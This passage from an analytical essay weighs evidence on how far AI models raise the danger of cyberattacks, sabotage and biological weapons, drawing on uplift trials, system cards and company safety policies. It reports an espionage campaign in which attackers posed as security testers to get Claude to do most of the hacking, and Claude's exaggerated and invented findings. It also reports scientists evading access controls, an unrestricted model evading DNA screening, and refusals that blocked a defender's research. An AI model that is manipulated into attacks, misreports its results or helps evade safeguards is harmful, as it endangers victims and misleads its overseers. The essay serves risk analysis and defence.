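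Biology trials have the same problem with time. A researcher who ran the laboratory trial with Active Site describes its lessons in a piece published by METR, which evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. He recommends running a large trial roughly every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still reliable. He also warns that such trials may underestimate what people could eventually do with a model, because participants have only a few weeks to learn to use it.

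### Experts

The novices in these trials often couldn't tell good advice from bad. Experts can, and they may need help with only one or two unfamiliar stages, so AI could be more useful to them even if it teaches them less. The best public evidence on this comes from system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model.

According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A 2025 trial gave uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. We can't infer a trend from these results because the tasks and participants changed along with the models.

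Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a trial with 33 biologists trained to doctoral level. Those with AI scored 0.64 on written plans, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet, and the difference was statistically significant. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. Like Zhang and colleagues' study, this was a desk exercise, so it is much better evidence that AI improves experts' plans than that it would improve their laboratory work.

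Later system cards rely more on expert opinion. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that biology experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. With so few judges and such different opinions, I wouldn't read much into small changes in these scores between models.

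The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates worked with people skilled at using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists did notice some subtle problems that the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

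Those seven may be right, but the exercise had no group working without AI, so it can't measure uplift. People are often poor judges of how much AI helps them, as the changing opinions in Active Site's trial suggest. The result is better evidence that a biologist from a neighbouring field can now get close to a specialist on paper. That matters for small groups like Aum's leaders, who wanted to avoid bringing in outsiders with the skills they lacked.

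Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, went through a similar exercise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an estimate from the model's system card that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The model evidently saved people a lot of time, but no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the graders didn't expect the plans to work. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that tests like this would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

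Anthropic already takes precautions on the assumption that its leading models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats that judgement, but concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The company has an interest in how people see its products, but here it has assumed more danger than the laboratory trials have shown.

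Nobody has properly tested the combination that seems most worrying, an expert using AI while doing practical work. A May 2026 review of published trials found none that measured this in a laboratory. Such trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and expensive to keep for weeks, and because success is harder to define when the work is new. A trial with biology students or recently qualified scientists would be easier to arrange and cover people who can already do the basic work and recognise at least some of a model's mistakes.

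| Trial | Participants | Models | Stage tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Three-day laboratory project | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | Core sequence: 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without; typical task: 1.4 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) |
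| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several 2025 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Biology problems at a desk | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Whole practice cyberattacks | No clear gain overall; on the easiest, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical people |
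| Anthropic, April 2026 | 33 biologists | Claude models | Written plans | Score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 9 people in five teams | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Written research plan | Generalists close to specialists; no group without AI |
| Anthropic, November 2026, quoted by Mowshowitz | 16 people in each of two scenarios | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Written research plans | Estimated 15 working days to reproduce without AI; feasibility no higher than 3 out of 10 |

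## Does it follow that AI adds little danger?

In the trials, AI improved people's written answers much more than their laboratory results. Together with the history of ransomware, sabotage and weapons programmes, this seems to support a reassuring argument:

1. Writing code or text is not the bottleneck in a sophisticated attack.
2. Language models supply only code and text.
3. The real bottlenecks, such as access, process knowledge, tacit knowledge and logistics, stay in place.
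4. Language models therefore add little danger.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because a stage can matter without being the bottleneck. In the imaginary four-stage operation, access was the weakest stage, but flawless code still raised the chance of success from 0.09 to 0.10. Over a million attempts, that would mean about 10,000 more successful attacks. To support the conclusion, the first premise would have to be that better code or text would help hardly anybody, which is much harder to believe.

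### Whether writing holds attackers back

A ransomware affiliate who can rent a working program gains little from a model that writes one. Writing code matters more to attackers whose programs stop working once defenders learn to recognise them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its tools and rebuilt those that were recognised. Without AI, programmers would have had to do this work each time. Attackers may therefore have to keep rewriting their code, and better detection adds to that work while AI reduces it.

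Finding unknown flaws used to take scarce skill too. Anthropic also describes a group, probably based in China, that used AI agents to search network equipment for such flaws. The group included two undergraduates, and its agents produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some of these may be useless, but the extortion gang Cl0p reportedly paid a few hundred thousand dollars for a single flaw, so finding even one usable flaw would save an attacker a lot of money.

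If the American agencies are right, the need to write code also held back some of the people who attacked Siemens controllers. Knowing what to break is probably still the harder part of sabotage, though.

In biology, whether the premise holds depends on the reader. Experts mostly have the information they need or know where to find it. In Active Site's trial, many novices made unworkable choices, partly because of bad advice from the models. Correct advice would have removed that obstacle, but most of the novices who made workable choices also failed.

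### Models that do the work

The chatbots of 2023 supplied little more than code and text. An agent also runs the code it writes, reads the result and chooses what to try next, so its user can get a finished job instead of instructions for doing it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known early case. In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and it then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

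People chose the targets and decided when to go from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Handing over 80 to 90 per cent of that work would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations, if people would otherwise have done all of it. The real gain was probably smaller. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

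The hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote new code mainly to connect them to Claude, which supports the claim that custom malware is not the bottleneck. But Claude did most of the work in the campaign, which refutes the claim that a model supplies only code.

Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the group was well resourced and professionally organised. Better evidence comes from a case in the spring of 2026, when one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 organisations, mostly linked to European politics, and got into at least 14. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would previously have needed a team. That is plausible, but nobody knows what this person could have done without AI.

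The company overstates its case when it says that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between states and small criminal groups. Its examples are mostly data thefts, and none shows an individual acquiring the knowledge behind Stuxnet or Fast16.

### A simulated office network

Tests make it easier to see what an agent can do without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated office network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

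The higher figure of six in ten comes from a newer version of the same model, which the institute tested for AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial network in three of ten attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

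In these tests, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the model doesn't have to choose a victim or get paid. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. But some real victims are not well defended. The intruder at Change Healthcare spent nine days inside the network before running the ransomware, which is not so different from having nobody watching.

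Evidence about what agents can't do also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

### What banned users asked for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for misusing Claude between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their activity using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most misuse in that period therefore broadly fitted the argument that AI adds little danger.

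Riskier use was growing, however. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 for the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may not be typical. The scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

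Their most interesting claim is that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly differ from the rest in their scaffolding, the software built around a model so that it can use tools and carry out one stage after another. The Chinese espionage group got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Anyone ranking attackers by number of techniques would have missed what made this group unusual.

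The claim relies heavily on one group, is partly a forecast, and may not hold for long. By September 2026, Anthropic had found several attackers using attack frameworks that anyone could download. Because scaffolding is itself code, a framework that only one group has can be nearly useless as a warning sign a year later, when everybody has it.

The premise that models supply only text has also failed for sabotage, since Booz Allen's agents moved real equipment in a laboratory. It holds up best in biology, where an agent can't handle living cells without an automated laboratory. Even there, agents can do more than answer questions. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe an older division of the risk, in which language models help novices and specialised biological software helps experts. They warn that coding agents could help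 people modify that software or build harmful versions of it. A RAND assessment notes that using such software well normally takes deep expertise, and that few tests have examined whether agents can choose and run it. The danger is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the danger from agents that hack.

### Whether the other bottlenecks stay in place

A model can make an obstacle smaller by teaching someone, explaining a failure or doing an assistant's job. Anthropic reports examples from other kinds of misuse. In one, a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Within hours of a field test that apparently failed, the group asked Claude why. There is no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon or that Claude's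 explanation was right, but it needed to recruit fewer engineers and could ask Claude about failures.

Troubleshooting matters particularly in biology, where experienced colleagues are valuable largely because they know why an experiment has failed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that its models had gone from below to above expert level on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But a novice still has to notice the relevant details and describe them, as the trials showed.

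Models can also do some management work. The Russian-speaking manager of a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts and criteria for scoring the staff's articles, and later recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. This help is useful, but Conti and Aum Shinrikyo had more serious problems than paperwork.

The evidence on logistics is similar. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries and draft enquiries about goods that European export controls prevented the bureau from buying directly. Claude did much of the clerical work, but suppliers still had to agree to sell. Contacting more suppliers raises the chance that one will agree, but also that one will become suspicious.

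AI can reduce the need for accomplices without removing it, as one dating-app fraud shows. Its operators ran about three AI personas for every real person, but they still had to hire people for live video calls. They needed fewer accomplices than before, and any of them could still talk to the police.

The bottleneck that AI has weakened most is access to computer networks, which the Argentine attacker got from an agent instead of a broker.

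### Five cases from biology

The September 2026 report also contains five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

| Subject | Main help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that causes severe joint pain | Editing research documents | Blocked a grant application, but the research continued |
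| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| The family of viruses that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms, officially for new medicines | Collecting and redesigning toxins on a computer | Largely did not block it |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Redesign on a computer and progress reports | Largely did not block it |

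Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, gave Anthropic too much credit by writing that it had blocked five concerning chats. Claude helped with most of this work before Anthropic banned the accounts.

People who read the report disagreed about how alarming it was. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, who called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic does not claim that; it says the users were working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though the plan to do the research at a military institute worried him.

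Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases were not enough to establish a link to any weapons programme. All the diseases are current public health threats, and armies study them to protect their own troops. The scientists had got round Anthropic's access restrictions, perhaps because they had something to hide, or perhaps because they wanted the same tools as their colleagues in other countries. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

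The report establishes that scientists working on dangerous subjects want these models enough to evade controls, and that the models save them work, but not that Claude made any experiment succeed. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical. That estimate is for weak models, and the same researcher might have got much more help from a strong one.

The users' backgrounds are the most important fact in these cases for the reassuring argument. Claude gave them mostly text and calculations, which roughly fits the second premise. But they already had scientific training, and at least some had laboratories and colleagues. People in that position have already overcome most of the bottlenecks in the third premise, so those bottlenecks offer little protection against them, even though they hold back everyone else.

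### The case for watching experts first

Experts can recognise a model's mistakes, ask it precise questions and test its suggestions. They are likely to benefit from a new model before novices do, so trials with experts would give earlier warning than trials with novices. By the time novices complete a difficult project with AI in a trial, people with some training may have been using similar models for months. Not all past attackers were novices. Aum's leaders included scientists, and the FBI concluded that a senior microbiologist sent the anthrax letters.

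An obvious objection is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon. That would mean 100 attempts among 100 million untrained people and 0.1 among 100,000 trained biologists. Novices would then be the greater danger unless experts were more than a thousand times as likely to succeed.

With the invented probabilities used earlier for strong and weak actors, an expert is about 59,000 times as likely as a novice to complete a five-step attack, but only 81 times as likely to complete a two-step one. This suggests watching experts first while attack chains are long, then paying more attention to novices if AI starts to remove whole steps.

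Recent assessments don't settle how much experts gain from AI. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* stated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The company also concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to design and use a new kind of weapon. Both can be true, since a model may help a great deal without replacing the best people in a field. The independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model could not replace these specialists, but warned that this conclusion depended too much on the judgement of a few experts.

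Watching experts also has a downside, because nearly all of them are doing legitimate work. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, called the company's approach to biology "a confused mixture of ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering".

### Targets, materials and profit

People who think AI adds little danger can fairly reply that attackers who use agents still need targets, materials or a way to profit. In the cyberattacks Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and in several of the most serious ones a person directed every step. The company concluded that AI mainly lowers attackers' costs and does little to change how much they can earn.

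Lower costs are enough to produce more victims, though. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a one-in-ten chance of earning $20,000, so it is worth $2,000 on average. Criminals will leave that firm alone if each attempt costs them $5,000 but attack it if each attempt costs $500, even though the ransom and the chance of getting it are the same.

The reply is stronger for biology, where an attacker still needs materials and somewhere to work, and for sabotage of a particular industrial plant. Officials still expect the danger to industry to grow. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, though such attacks could happen without destroying any machinery.

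Defenders use the same models. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core software in one month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

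Three weeks later the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and in early December the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner. Faster fixes don't protect an organisation that fails to install them, and a factory that can't easily stop production may have to wait longer to do so than a software company. Guru and colleagues may be right to expect that AI will help defenders more in the long run, after a difficult transition, but that would not help this year's victims much.

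### Who can still rely on the argument

The argument survives for some attackers and fails for others, so a single answer for "AI-assisted attacks" would mislead.

| Attacker | Does AI add little danger? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Established ransomware gang | No | It already has programs, but agents save labour and find access |
| Lone data thief | No | Agents can replace much of a team |
| Novice who wants to destroy machinery | Partly | Agents may reach the controls, but the plant's details are harder to get |
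| State group with industrial engineers | Probably not | It has the process knowledge, and AI can shorten the other stages |
| Novice without a laboratory | Mostly, for now | Correct text leaves practical work and materials to obtain |
| Trained biologist with a laboratory | Uncertain | Few other bottlenecks remain, but nobody has measured the gain in practical work |

The argument is weakest for ransomware and data theft, where almost the whole attack takes place on computers. The best remaining reassurance is that victims may refuse to pay, but refusals protect targets only if criminals eventually give up.

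The argument that AI adds little danger is strongest for an untrained person seeking a biological weapon without a laboratory, materials or experienced help. Even then, it means only that any one attempt is unlikely to succeed, and it depends partly on developers continuing to block dangerous requests. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out in Gounder that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary and that no American policy required developers to assess their models for such risks.

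## Threat models built on stages rather than on code

With a threat model built on stages, analysts assess what each attacker lacks at each stage and whether a language model supplies it. This can explain why the same language model might help a lone data thief a great deal and someone without a laboratory hardly at all. A threat model built on code can't explain that difference, because whether a language model can write malware or laboratory instructions doesn't depend on the attacker.

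The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, similarly advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, techniques, stages and likely damage, and to look for bottlenecks where AI would help. Recording how good the evidence is for each judgement would also help readers tell guesses from findings when both appear in a table.

In the next two tables, "measured" means someone has counted or tested that particular thing, "inferred" means it follows from individual cases or from a test of something similar, and "unknown" means no published evidence comes close to settling it.

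### A worked example: an established ransomware gang

| Stage | What is scarce | Does a model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | Very little, since affiliates can rent or copy one (measured) | Yes, but the gang already has one (inferred) |
| Getting in | Time to look for weak accounts and systems (inferred) | To a large extent (inferred) |
| Working through the network | Skilled people's time (inferred) | Yes on undefended test networks (measured); against alert defenders (unknown) |
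| Getting paid | Victims willing to pay (measured) | Perhaps a little, through better threats (unknown) |
| Keeping the money | Honest partners and safe launderers (inferred) | No (inferred) |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the gang tries to break into 1,000 organisations a year, gets into 5 per cent of them, holds half of those to ransom, and collects from a quarter of the victims. That makes 25 victims and about six payments a year. If AI agents let the gang try 3,000 organisations and nothing else changes, there will be 75 victims and about 19 payments.

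Stopping the gang from using an AI model to write ransomware would change none of these figures, because the gang rents its ransomware. Better account security would bring the number of victims back to 25 if it cut the gang's break-in success rate from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If instead the share of victims who paid fell from 25 per cent to 8.3 per cent, the gang's income would return to its old level, but it would still have broken into 75 organisations.

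The entry for alert defenders is unknown, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to pay people to watch its network. Doing so is probably worthwhile as long as attackers' AI tools remain easy to detect.

### Plants and biological weapons

| Stage | Novice attacking a plant | State group attacking a plant | Novice seeking a biological weapon | Trained biologist seeking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
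| Code or text | Scarce; a model supplies much of it (inferred) | Not very scarce; a model saves time (inferred) | Scarce; a model supplies much of it (measured) | Partly scarce; a model improves written plans (measured) |
| Access | Scarce at well-run plants; agents help (inferred) | Scarce at guarded sites; agents help elsewhere (inferred) | A laboratory is scarce; a model doesn't supply one (inferred) | Often not scarce (inferred) |
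| Knowledge and skill | Scarce; a model knows general engineering but not the site (inferred) | Time to study the site is scarce; a model's effect is unknown | Scarce; a model seems to help modestly (measured, but imprecisely) | Less scarce; a model's effect on practical work is unknown |
| People, materials and money | Little needed (inferred) | Not scarce (inferred) | Scarce; a model does paperwork (inferred) | Partly scarce; a model's effect is unknown |

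Only three of the sixteen entries rest on measurements, and two of those are about text, so we know most about the stage where a model's help is least surprising. This is partly because a written test is cheap to repeat for every new model, whereas a laboratory trial like Active Site's is slow and expensive.

### How the companies define danger

AI companies also publish threat models, in policies that specify which model abilities require stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a replacement for OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was coming. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*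 (2026) still sorted its biology tests under the existing levels, High and Critical.

| Threshold | Defining words | Kind of danger | Bottleneck it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Help to novices | Knowledge and ordinary skill |
| Anthropic, new ones | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Help to experts | A few leading specialists |
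| OpenAI, High biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Help to novices | Knowledge and ordinary skill |
| OpenAI, Critical biology | Can "enable an expert", or does the work "without human intervention" | Help to experts, or autonomous action | Rare expertise, or people to do the work |
| OpenAI, High cyber | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Mostly autonomous action | Labour and usable flaws |
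| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Attacks "given only a high level desired goal", or finds and exploits zero-days unaided | Autonomous action | Rare expertise |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" | Help to people with limited means | Resources, and whatever they would have bought |
| Google, cyber | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Help to anyone | None named |

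OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Most participants in the laboratory trials had less relevant training than that. Poor results from undergraduates with little laboratory experience are therefore weak evidence that a model is below either company's threshold.

Anthropic's second biological threshold contains the most specific claim about a bottleneck. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. To meet the threshold, a model would have to get that team through the whole chain, including delivery. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably object that adding one expert is not enough, as the slow start of the Soviet institute full of civilian specialists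 suggests. If she is right, a model could replace the specialist and the programme could still fail. The threshold would then give a warning too early, which is better than too late.

Google sorts attackers by resources instead of skill. That works for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, but it is unclear where a skilled biologist with modest savings and access to an employer's laboratory would fit.

The companies differ more on cyber. OpenAI's High threshold describes the labour shortage that agents seem to have relieved in autumn 2026. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, although the company has published some of the best evidence about them. Anthropic says its policy concentrates on the most catastrophic risks and that the company handles others elsewhere.

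Policies like these don't handle harm that builds up from many small attacks well. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Change Healthcare attack cost its parent company about $3 billion, so it would take dozens of attacks on that scale to meet the definition. OpenAI's High cyber threshold does account for the volume of attacks, but a company that looked only for single disasters would miss most of the harm ransomware causes.

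The policies also use different baselines for comparing models. OpenAI's biological threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons mentions the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline makes it easier to see how small increases in risk add up. If each of ten releases makes attackers 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the last, no single release looks alarming, but together they make success about 2.6 times as likely. Google gives up some of this advantage because, when deciding whether to release a model, it can take into account that a rival's model is already as capable.

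### What the tests measure

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical cyber threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and it also did well on flaws disclosed too recently for it to have learned the answers. In sessions led by experts, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

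This is strong evidence that models now supply a skill that criminals used to pay heavily for. But the tests measure little about the later stages of an attack, because the results would be the same whether or not the user could collect a ransom or knew what would wreck a compressor. Once a model scores 100 per cent on a test, that test also can't measure further progress.

Knowledge tests in biology have a similar gap. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test, against 21.6 per cent for experts with doctorates. This does not show that the model makes its users nearly three times as good at virology. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows rather than what a member of the public could get from it. The test also supplies a clear question, as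 other written tests do.

SecureBio also tested whether the model, working as an agent, could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version of the model without safeguards reached 78 to 107 per cent of the published performance. This supports the worry that coding agents could give specialised software to people who couldn't have built it themselves, but it doesn't show that anyone could turn the software's output into something that works in a laboratory.

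*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. The biology tests in the GPT-6.2 system card, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), show progress but still fall short of such an estimate.

In one of them, the model has to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. This is closer to an expert's judgement than a quiz is, and the model can't have read the answers. But 21 results is a very small sample. If each result required one yes-or-no prediction, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9 per cent of the time.

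Another test, by the company Sequitur Research, comes closest to covering a whole stage. The company put the model in charge of a simulated automated laboratory and asked it to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once it had started.

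The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so its results are weak evidence about an attacker who has no laboratory or can't buy supplies. A simulator can also reproduce only the mishaps its designers thought of, and much tacit knowledge concerns mishaps they didn't think of. OpenAI admits that it has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The test could still be valuable if the company repeats it and compares the results with what happens in a real automated laboratory.

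OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would produce dangerous new ideas in response to vague questions, and they found it weak at this. That is mildly reassuring about the first stage, choosing what to attempt, for people who lack specialised knowledge, but much less so for an expert who already has an idea.

### Defences at the scarce stages

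Account security comes first for most organisations, because network attackers nearly always need a way in and ordinary weaknesses still provide one, as they did at Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare. Agents make this defence more valuable because they can search for overlooked accounts that human attackers don't have time to look for.

At industrial plants, separating operational technology (OT) from the office network adds another stage for attackers to get through. This delayed the attackers of Ukraine's electricity companies by months, but AI agents have since crossed a test network in minutes, so someone now has to monitor the connection between the two networks. Plants should also protect their engineering files, which contain local details that a model can't learn from textbooks, and keep enough staff who can run the equipment by hand.

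Action against ransom payments and laundering targets the last stage of a ransomware attack, and the Colonial and LockBit cases show that police can take away a gang's money and its affiliates. Good backups also help, because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay. But a hospital with patients waiting may not be able to refuse to pay, and none of these measures deters a state that wants damage rather than money.

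In biology, the equivalent is to guard materials. Many researchers order custom DNA from companies. To screen an order, the company compares it with the DNA of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The second check matters because many legitimate scientists study dangerous organisms, so the company can't decide whether to fill an order from the sequence alone.

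The law has lagged behind, and screening has depended mainly on voluntary promises and conditions on public funding. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory rules in December 2025, but they have no force until they become law.

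Screening has known gaps. Not every supplier does it, some suppliers check customers less well than others, and it does little about a trusted scientist who already has the material. Screening software also needs other safeguards around it. SecureBio found that an unrestricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra was fairly good at evading the software, though every version with production safeguards refused to try. Even imperfect screening limits access to material that AI doesn't supply, so it should keep much of its value if models become better at teaching.

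Limits on model access, by contrast, are meant to stop the model from relieving a shortage. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features at first. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor.

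That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. Having several layers also helps when one of them is weak. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate filters switched off, the model refused only 2 per cent of the requests in one high-risk test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

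These limits also hinder defenders. Turner gave up trying to fact-check his biosecurity review with AI agents after nearly every model refused. And limits protect the public only if other companies adopt them, as Google says in its framework. Anthropic now separates what it promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

### Two ways to be wrong

Defenders can make the mistake of relying on a bottleneck that AI is eroding, as a water utility does if it leaves its controllers exposed because few hackers understand pumps. They can also waste money on a stage that was never a bottleneck, as when a government treats every AI-written ransomware program as an emergency even though gangs can rent better ones.

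The first mistake usually costs more. Suppose that monitoring the link between a utility's office and control networks costs $50,000 a year, and that a serious attack through that link would cost $20 million. The monitoring is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of such an attack by more than a quarter of a percentage point. That can be true even if attackers don't yet know how to break pumps, as long as they might learn.

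The second mistake matters because the same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is big enough. Utilities and health services have fixed budgets, so spending on the wrong stage leaves less for the right one. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, so caution is a noticeable expense even for a rich company. Restrictions on biology also slow down legitimate researchers, including some whom defenders need.

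The safest investments are those that help whichever view of the bottleneck is correct. A second login check is useful against a teenager, a gang with AI agents and a foreign intelligence service, although it won't be enough to stop the intelligence service. Restrictions that make sense only if novices are about to build biological weapons need better evidence or a larger possible harm to justify them. In biology, the possible harm is large enough that some of these restrictions are probably justified now.

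### Signs that would call for a revision

| Sign | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Total ransom payments rise along with the number of attacks | Victims' refusal to pay limits gangs less than it did in 2025 |
| Someone without engineering training destroys a chosen machine with a model's help | Lack of process knowledge no longer protects ordinary plants |
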